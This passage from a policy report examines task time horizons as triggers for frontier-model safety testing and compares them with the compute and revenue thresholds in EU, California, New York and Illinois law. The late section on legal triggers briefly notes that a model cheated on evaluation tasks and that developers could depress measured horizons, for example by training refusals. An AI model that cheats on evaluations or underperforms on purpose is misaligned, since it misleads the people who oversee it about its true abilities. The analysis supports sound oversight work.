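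The first stage can fail in two ways. In a false negative, a dangerous model scores below the trigger and nobody tests it further. In a false positive, a harmless model scores above the trigger and the developer runs unnecessary tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes both errors for filters based on compute, which may miss small harmful models and send evaluators too many large benign ones.

Suppose 100 models include ten dangerous ones. A general score flags nine of the dangerous models and a fifth of the 90 harmless ones. Full tests then correctly identify 95% of the dangerous models they are run on but misclassify 10% of the harmless ones as dangerous. A developer could also add quick tests for each danger, as METR's template does, and run the full tests if either the general score or a quick test score is too high. In the last column of the table, the quick tests alone flag 80% of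 the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. All the errors are independent.

| Expected result | Full tests for every model | General score first | General score or quick danger tests first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests needed | 100 | 27 | 35 |
| Dangerous models missed | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Harmless models given safeguards | 9 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Screening with the general score avoids 73 full tests and spares most of the harmless models unneeded safeguards, but it triples the number of dangerous models missed. Screening can't catch a dangerous model that the full tests would miss, so it can only add misses. Adding the quick tests removes most of the extra misses but requires eight more full tests.

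In practice, a general score's errors are unlikely to be independent. The models it misses are mostly of particular kinds, such as models that design proteins, and lowering the trigger would hardly help catch them. METR's condition about chemical and biological data is a better remedy because it requires full testing for such models whatever their general scores.

### Horizons when safeguards began

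Past decisions roughly show where a time-horizon trigger would have to be set. The table lists models for which Anthropic or OpenAI first applied stronger safeguards against a particular danger, and some that followed soon after. The third column shows a horizon METR had already published for an earlier model, and the last column shows the horizon METR later published for the listed model. Horizons for 2025 decisions come from suite 1.0.

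| Model and danger | Date of safeguards | Earlier model's horizon | METR's figure for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology | May 2025 | o3: under 2 h | No entry in METR's update log |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | July 2025 | o3: under 2 h | No entry in METR's update log |
| GPT-5, biology | August 2025 | o3: under 2 h | 2 h 17 min, the same month |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, hacking | 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.5: 5 h 20 min | Published 15 days later |
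| GPT-5.4 Thinking, hacking | 5 March 2026 | Opus 4.6: about 12 h | Published 36 days later |
| GPT-6 Astra, hacking (Critical) | 1 September 2026 | Mythos Preview: at least 16 h | About a working week, published 80 days later |

The table includes GPT-5.4 Thinking because it was the first general-purpose model to which OpenAI applied its safeguards for High hacking ability, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI had previously used them only on a specialised coding model.

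A trigger would have to be set below two hours to precede every one of these decisions. On METR's suite 1.0, no model passed two hours until GPT-5 in August 2025, so a trigger at the bottom of Anthropic's old two-to-eight-hour checkpoint would have come too late for Opus 4. On METR's later suite, o3, which was released a month before Opus 4, has a horizon of 2 hours 1 minute. But METR published that suite only in January 2026, and a score for an OpenAI model would not have obliged Anthropic to act.

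One hour is also an awkward trigger because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's previous model, had a horizon of 59 minutes on the old suite and an hour on the new one. Whether it met the trigger would have depended on a single minute. It would have passed a 45-minute trigger on either suite. Anthropic released it three months before Opus 4, a year before GPT-5.3-Codex and about a year and a half before Astra became the first model at OpenAI's Critical level. Opus 4 would almost certainly have passed 45 minutes too, since it is a stronger model from the same company.

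METR's update log names 19 models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, added in April 2025, to Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, plus some Qwen models listed as a group. Three of the 19 are in the table above. At least six of the other 16 had horizons above 45 minutes: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Some of the rest, such as the older DeepSeek-V3, may have been below 45 minutes. The trigger would have sent between six and 16 additional models to full testing in just over a year.

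Few of these can confidently be called false alarms. The clearest cases are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic judged did not need ASL-3 protections, and o3, which OpenAI did not class as High for biology. But both companies' models were already close to their biological thresholds, so testing these two was hardly a waste.

The trigger would have changed little at the leading companies, which already test their strongest models for specific dangers. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release. By early 2026, a 45-minute trigger would in effect have required every leading developer to test every new model. METR notes that the developers that postpone intensive tests until their models approach the frontier have not yet trained frontier models. A general trigger is most useful for these developers, and for regulators deciding which of many smaller developers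 to examine.

### Who measures, and how well

A policy could use METR's published horizons as the trigger, but METR advises readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and gives priority to evaluations that help assess autonomy risk, whereas biology and hacking prompted the safeguards in the table. In May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had done as well as Mythos Preview on nearly all of AISI's longest hacking tasks, so it was among the most capable models at hacking.

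Delay is a separate problem. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR has to arrange secure access first if the model is not public. The results for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking came after OpenAI had released the models. The delay matters because people can use a released model before the results arrive, so a screening test has to finish before release, as Microsoft's does. For dangers that arise inside the company, it has to run during training. Growth in horizons during the delay is small compared with the error in any single estimate. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow by about 9% in two weeks and 25% in 36 days.

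Developers could run the tests themselves, but METR keeps its tasks private and uses only providers that don't retain the data. A developer that held the tasks could train on them, deliberately or by accident. An outside evaluator could instead keep the tasks and run them on each developer's unreleased model. Evaluators could also estimate missing horizons from a score that is easier to obtain, as Naam did with the Epoch Capabilities Index. These estimates would be accurate enough to distinguish a ten-minute horizon from a five-hour one, but not to determine whether a model near the trigger has crossed it.

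Scores also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Before running its main tests, METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that runs the agent and to fix failures unrelated to ability. The choice of software can determine whether a model reaches the trigger. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have reached a two-hour trigger in METR's standard set-up but not in OpenAI's own coding tool.

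A developer could avoid full tests by making less effort at the screening stage. METR's template addresses this for developers that include agent benchmarks by committing them to try several set-ups, train the model to use tools, and read transcripts for simple failures. A rule could also count the best result from any set-up the evaluator has tried. That would produce more false alarms, but at this stage they would only add testing time. OpenAI's framework similarly treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in the real world.

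### Triggers based on change

Once a developer's models have passed a fixed level, it can't indicate when to retest, because every later model passes it too. Several policies therefore tie testing to how much a model has changed since the last full test.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. That meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. METR's template similarly calls for a full test of the first model to pass the general thresholds, then of any model with four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance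 rises sixfold.

Anthropic once estimated that effective compute for leading models was growing 35-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes about 4.7 months and a sixfold rise about six months. The compute rule would therefore usually take effect first under the first two policies, but at Naver the calendar rule would, unless its systems improved unusually fast.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models has a broader version of this rule. Companies that sign it run lighter tests at trigger points defined by measures such as time, training compute or stage of development, and use the results to decide whether to do a fuller assessment.

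The same idea could work with time horizons. A developer would run full tests whenever a model's horizon reached, say, twice that of the last fully tested model. The comparison has to be with the last tested model, not the last released one, because small steps add up. Four releases that each lengthen the horizon by 20% together more than double it, though none of them looks important alone. OpenAI worried about this kind of accumulation when it classed ChatGPT agent as High.

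Measuring the change between two models also avoids some of the error in measuring their levels, because errors that affect both models alike largely cancel in the ratio of their horizons. Suppose each model's horizon is as uncertain as that of Opus 4.5 (a standard deviation of 0.371 in the natural logarithm), and that half the variance is common to both. The logarithm of the ratio then has the same standard deviation, and a model with no real improvement would appear to have at least doubled the horizon only about 3% of the time.

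However, a doubling rule would have missed all three biology decisions of 2025. Opus 4 would have needed a horizon of 1 hour 58 minutes to double that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no model passed two hours on the suite then in use until August. GPT-5's horizon was well short of twice o3's. A six-month limit would not have helped either, because each of these models came out less than six months after its predecessor.

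The rule could trigger at a 25% increase instead, but then an unimproved model would trigger it about 27% of the time. Biological ability had been approaching the threshold over several models, so the last step did not have to be large in software terms. When the previous full test has left a model just below a danger threshold, the developer should test again after a small general gain, or even without one. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, uses earlier results more directly. It presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if the model scores lower on relevant benchmarks than another organisation's model that tests have shown to be definitively below that threshold.

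A ratio is also hard to measure near the top of the suite's range. With Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Mythos Preview at 16 or more, the ratio might have been 1.3 or 3. Under a doubling rule, Anthropic could have argued that nobody had shown a doubling, unless the rule also triggered the full tests for any result beyond the suite's range.

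## Training compute and task length as legal triggers

The screening rules at Magic and Microsoft bind only the companies that wrote them. A law has to define the models it covers in terms that every developer can apply and courts can enforce. As of December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all define covered models mainly by training compute, and none of their laws mentions task length.

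### Four laws

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the Act's classification rule as it stood in July 2026, lists two ways a model can enter this class. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, and which evaluators can also establish with benchmarks. The second is for the Commission to designate the model individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

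Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the criteria the Commission has to consider when it designates a model, including the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results, its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The European Commission's help desk for the AI Act adds that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for the models that typically underlie AI agents. A long time horizon is evidence of autonomy, so the Commission could already cite one in designating a model trained with less than 10^25 operations.

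California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework that includes its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

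New York and Illinois use the same two tests. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds yearly audits by an independent third party. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, and that a December 2025 White House order began a process that might lead to a federal reporting standard overriding such state laws. The firm thinks it is unclear whether that standard would survive a legal challenge unless Congress clearly authorised it.

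| Law | Compute line | Company test | Status in December 2026 | Built-in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | None | In force | Commission must amend the line when necessary |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue, for the heavier duties | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yearly reports from 2028 |
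| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Yearly reports from 2029 |

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can work out its training compute before it starts. Suppose it rents 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and expects to use 40% of their capacity. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 useful operations a second. A run of 100 days takes about 6.9 × 10^25 operations, and a run of 145 days passes 10^26. So when the developer books the chips, it knows which laws will apply. Using 45% of capacity instead of 40% would raise the total by only an eighth.

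EU lawmakers gave a similar reason for using compute. The recital that Mishcon de Reya prints beside the criteria calls compute one of the "relevant approximations" for a model's capabilities, and notes that people may better understand a model's full abilities once it is on the market. The Frontier Model Forum points out that more compute has so far tended to produce more capable models.

California law requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review of the law's definitions, whether developers can tell before training or release that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute meets the first two criteria well but the third less well, because the developer holds the records and outsiders usually have to estimate the amount used.

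The compute total can be disputed even with the records. The EU recital counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The state laws count the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but don't mention synthetic data. If a company spends 6 × 10^25 operations on the original run, 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on synthetic data, its total is 9 × 10^25 without the synthetic data and 1.1 × 10^26 with it, and whether the state laws apply could depend on which total is used. Once a court had decided what to count, the total could be calculated from the records.

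### Why the compute line ages

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer training operations. Suppose they cut the number needed to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A threshold of 10^26 would then no longer cover some models as capable as those it was written to cover.

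A newer model may also use less training compute than an older one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, because OpenAI had focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model. If GPT-4.5 had taken 2 × 10^26 operations and GPT-5 had taken 8 × 10^25, the state laws would have covered only GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was the first model that METR measured with a task horizon above two hours, and OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards to it.

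Smaller models can catch up by training on the output of larger ones. On Anthropic's general capability index, its mid-tier Claude Sonnet 5.5 came within about a point of Opus 5.5. This shows that a product's tier is a poor guide to its ability, though it does not prove that Sonnet took less compute to train.

Training-compute thresholds also miss computing done at the time of use. In Lyptus Research's hacking tests, a larger token budget more than tripled the best horizon but left the models' training compute unchanged, so a compute threshold could not reflect the gain. An attacker decides how much computing to use, possibly long after the developer has filed its paperwork.

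A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of the later models will be well behind the best, and regulators will have to decide which deserve attention.

### Official moves towards measured capability

The AI Act already allows the Commission to change the method by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole Act. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators. The July 2026 text still had the original 10^25 figure and no numerical benchmark.

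The United States government went further in June 2026, but only for hacking, with an executive order under which officials designate a "covered frontier model" by its cyber capabilities rather than its training compute. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that officials set the threshold through a classified benchmarking process, that the director of the National Security Agency makes the designation, and that the order rules out mandatory licensing. Developers who take part give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework was ready by its 1 August deadline but that the White House would not disclose its contents.

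This threshold is domain-specific, and its secrecy shows a difficulty that any legal capability test would face. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that publishing the benchmark could help adversaries learn which exploits the government can detect. But while it stays secret, researchers, journalists and smaller companies cannot know what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that developers may ask the government whether a model is in scope, which helps only the company that asks.

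De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the government published thresholds such as encryption bit length but kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by secret tests. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* is less concerned about the secrecy. It argues that the science is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe, and that the framework mainly gives the government an early look at new abilities.

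### Could a law use task length?

A task-length trigger would fit poorly with California's preference for knowing early whether a law applies, because evaluators can measure a horizon only once a model exists. A developer could forecast the horizon instead. Suppose its current model has a four-hour horizon and its next model will be ready in six months. The forecast is about 12.7 hours if horizons double every 3.6 months, and about 7.2 hours if they double every seven. If the trigger were eight hours, the developer would not know at the start of training whether the law would apply.

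Lawmakers could base coverage on the developer's previous models. Once an evaluator had measured a task horizon above two hours for one of a company's models, the law would cover all of that company's later models, whatever their training compute. A company's first such model would still come as a surprise, so the law would have to give the company time to comply.

Someone also has to measure task length. METR has no legal power to demand access, and a developer testing its own model would have an interest in the result. A regulator could appoint an evaluator and copy the rules that Illinois sets for auditors. Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying payment to the findings. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, but it checks compliance with the law rather than measuring the model.

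Money is a smaller obstacle than time and expertise. METR needs one to two weeks to test a model, and the 2,529 hours of paid human work behind its original suite would cost about $380,000 at $150 an hour. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer under the state laws, and the same suite can be used for every company. From 2027 New York will charge large developers a share of its AI office's running costs, and a similar charge could pay for such tests.

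A company can get under a compute threshold by training a smaller model or using better algorithms. Training a smaller model may reduce the danger, but a company can lower a measured horizon without making its model any safer, for example by choosing poor agent software or training the model to refuse some of the tasks. It could also dispute how to score cheating by the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended on that choice, so a law would have to set the scoring rule in advance.

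The width of the interval would cause the most trouble if a statute referred to a model's true horizon, because a judge would then have to decide what that was. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 3 hours 34 minutes on suite 1.1, with an interval from 1 hour 57 minutes to eight hours. Treating the horizon as log-normal again gives roughly a 95% chance that the true figure is above two hours. If the trigger were two hours, a regulator would win under the usual civil standard, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. It would lose if the law required the whole interval to be above the trigger, because the lower end is three minutes short.

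An eight-hour trigger has the opposite problem. On the earlier estimate, there was about a one-in-seven chance that Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed eight hours. The developer would win under the civil standard of proof, even though a precautionary law may be meant to address a chance of that size. To cover such cases, lawmakers would have to put the burden of proof on the developer or set the trigger well below the level that worries them.

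Lawmakers could avoid most disputes over uncertainty in task-length estimates by basing the trigger on the measured result. The law would apply to any model whose task length the appointed evaluator, following a published procedure, measured at two hours or more. A company could still claim that the evaluator had departed from the procedure, or ask for a second run, but it could not escape the law by pointing to a wide confidence interval. Some models would fall on the wrong side of the line by chance. Many legal limits have this problem, and it is easier to accept when crossing the line leads only to further tests.

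A company would probably also want to inspect the tasks, which METR keeps private. The Illinois law lets developers protect trade secrets by making auditors review material on site and restricting notes and copies. An expert chosen by the company could examine disputed tasks under the same conditions. The regulator could publish everything else, including the formula, the version of the suite and the scores of older models.

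Changes to the suite are harder to manage. If a law had set a three-hour trigger measured on whichever suite METR was using, it would have begun to cover GPT-5 when METR moved to suite 1.1, though neither the model nor the statute had changed. Lawmakers would in effect have let a private organisation decide whom the law covers. They could name a fixed version instead, but METR called suite 1.1 nearly saturated a month after introducing it.

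A regulator could adopt each new version of a benchmark by formal decision and apply it only to models released afterwards. Under the AI Act, the Commission's power to supplement benchmarks might cover this. California's procedure would be slow, because the department only makes recommendations and the legislature must act on them. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold between yearly reviews.

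Task length has an advantage over training compute in external verification, the last of California's three aims. Anyone with access to a released model and a good set of tasks can estimate its horizon, while estimates of its training compute depend on guesses about chips and running time. For a model that a company keeps to itself, outsiders can estimate neither without the company's cooperation.

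### Company size

New York's legislature first passed a version of its AI safety law that applied to developers who had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). The final law replaced this test with California's definitions. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have covered anyone who trained a model with computing worth at least $100 million at cloud prices.

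As hardware gets cheaper, a training run needs more compute to meet a fixed cost test. In the example of 20,000 chips, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or $139 million at $2 an hour. If prices fell by 30% in a year, the same run would cost $97 million and no longer meet a $100 million test. This spares developers who are behind the leaders, but it also exempts models as capable as those the test used to cover.

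Revenue is simpler to check because companies already keep audited accounts. The state laws also count affiliates' revenue so that a company cannot hide income in a subsidiary. But revenue is only loosely connected to danger. A new laboratory with billions from investors and no customers could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and avoid the duty to publish a safety framework. California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

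A test based on company size alone would have the advantage of covering everything a large company builds, including efficient models below the compute threshold and models it never releases. The state laws, however, impose duties only for frontier models. Company size is a better basis for company-wide duties, such as protecting whistleblowers or securing computers, than for deciding which safeguards each model needs.

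| | Training compute | Time horizon | Company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows | Before training | After training, or from its previous model | At the end of the year |
| Who measures | The developer, from its records | An outside evaluator with private tasks | Accountants |
| Cost | A calculation | One to two weeks per model, plus building the suite | Almost none |
| Uncertainty | Small, given the records | Fourfold range for Opus 4.5, twelvefold for Opus 4.6 | Very small |
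| Ways to get below it | Better algorithms, smaller runs | Weak testing, refusals, disputes over cheating | Few |
| What weakens it over time | Algorithms, computing at the time of use | Suite ceilings and revisions | Inflation |
| Main misses | Efficient models | Biological design models, short expert advice | Rich laboratories without sales |

### Compute first, horizon second

A task-length test could fit between the compute filter and the capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommend. A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold would notify the regulator before starting it. The appointed evaluator would then measure the model's task horizon before its release or extensive internal use. If the horizon exceeded two hours, or the range the test suite can measure, the developer would have to accept outside tests for biological, cyber and autonomy risks.

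The workload looks manageable under the projection that Crowell & Moring cite, in which the number of models rises from 30 in 2027 to 200 in 2030, or about 57 new models a year. At two weeks each, evaluating them would take about 113 weeks a year, so a little more than two evaluations would be in progress at once, on average.

Since the first stage would lead only to a measurement, lawmakers could set the compute line low. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, then in two years the EU's 10^25 line will cover most of what a 10^26 line covers now. Keeping a company regulated once one of its models has passed a two-hour task horizon would also deal with cases like GPT-5, but not with a newcomer whose first strong model needed little compute. The Commission could designate such a model individually, but the definitions in the state laws include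 no similar power.

The second stage would also exclude fewer models over time. The leading models' horizons passed two hours in 2025, and if the trend continues, models well behind them will follow, until nearly every model above the compute line also exceeds the horizon trigger. The regulator could then use a relative test, covering models whose horizons are within, say, two doublings of the best model's. The AI Act's standard is already relative, since the recital defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models'. However, a relative test would stop covering older models as the best ones improved, even if the older models were no less dangerous than before.

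Developers would probably also ask for the reverse, where a short horizon exempts a model from duties triggered by its compute. That might be reasonable for tests of autonomous behaviour, because an agent that cannot sustain an hour's work is unlikely to be dangerous by itself. It would be a mistake for biology, because a model with a horizon of a few minutes might still give a person dangerous advice.
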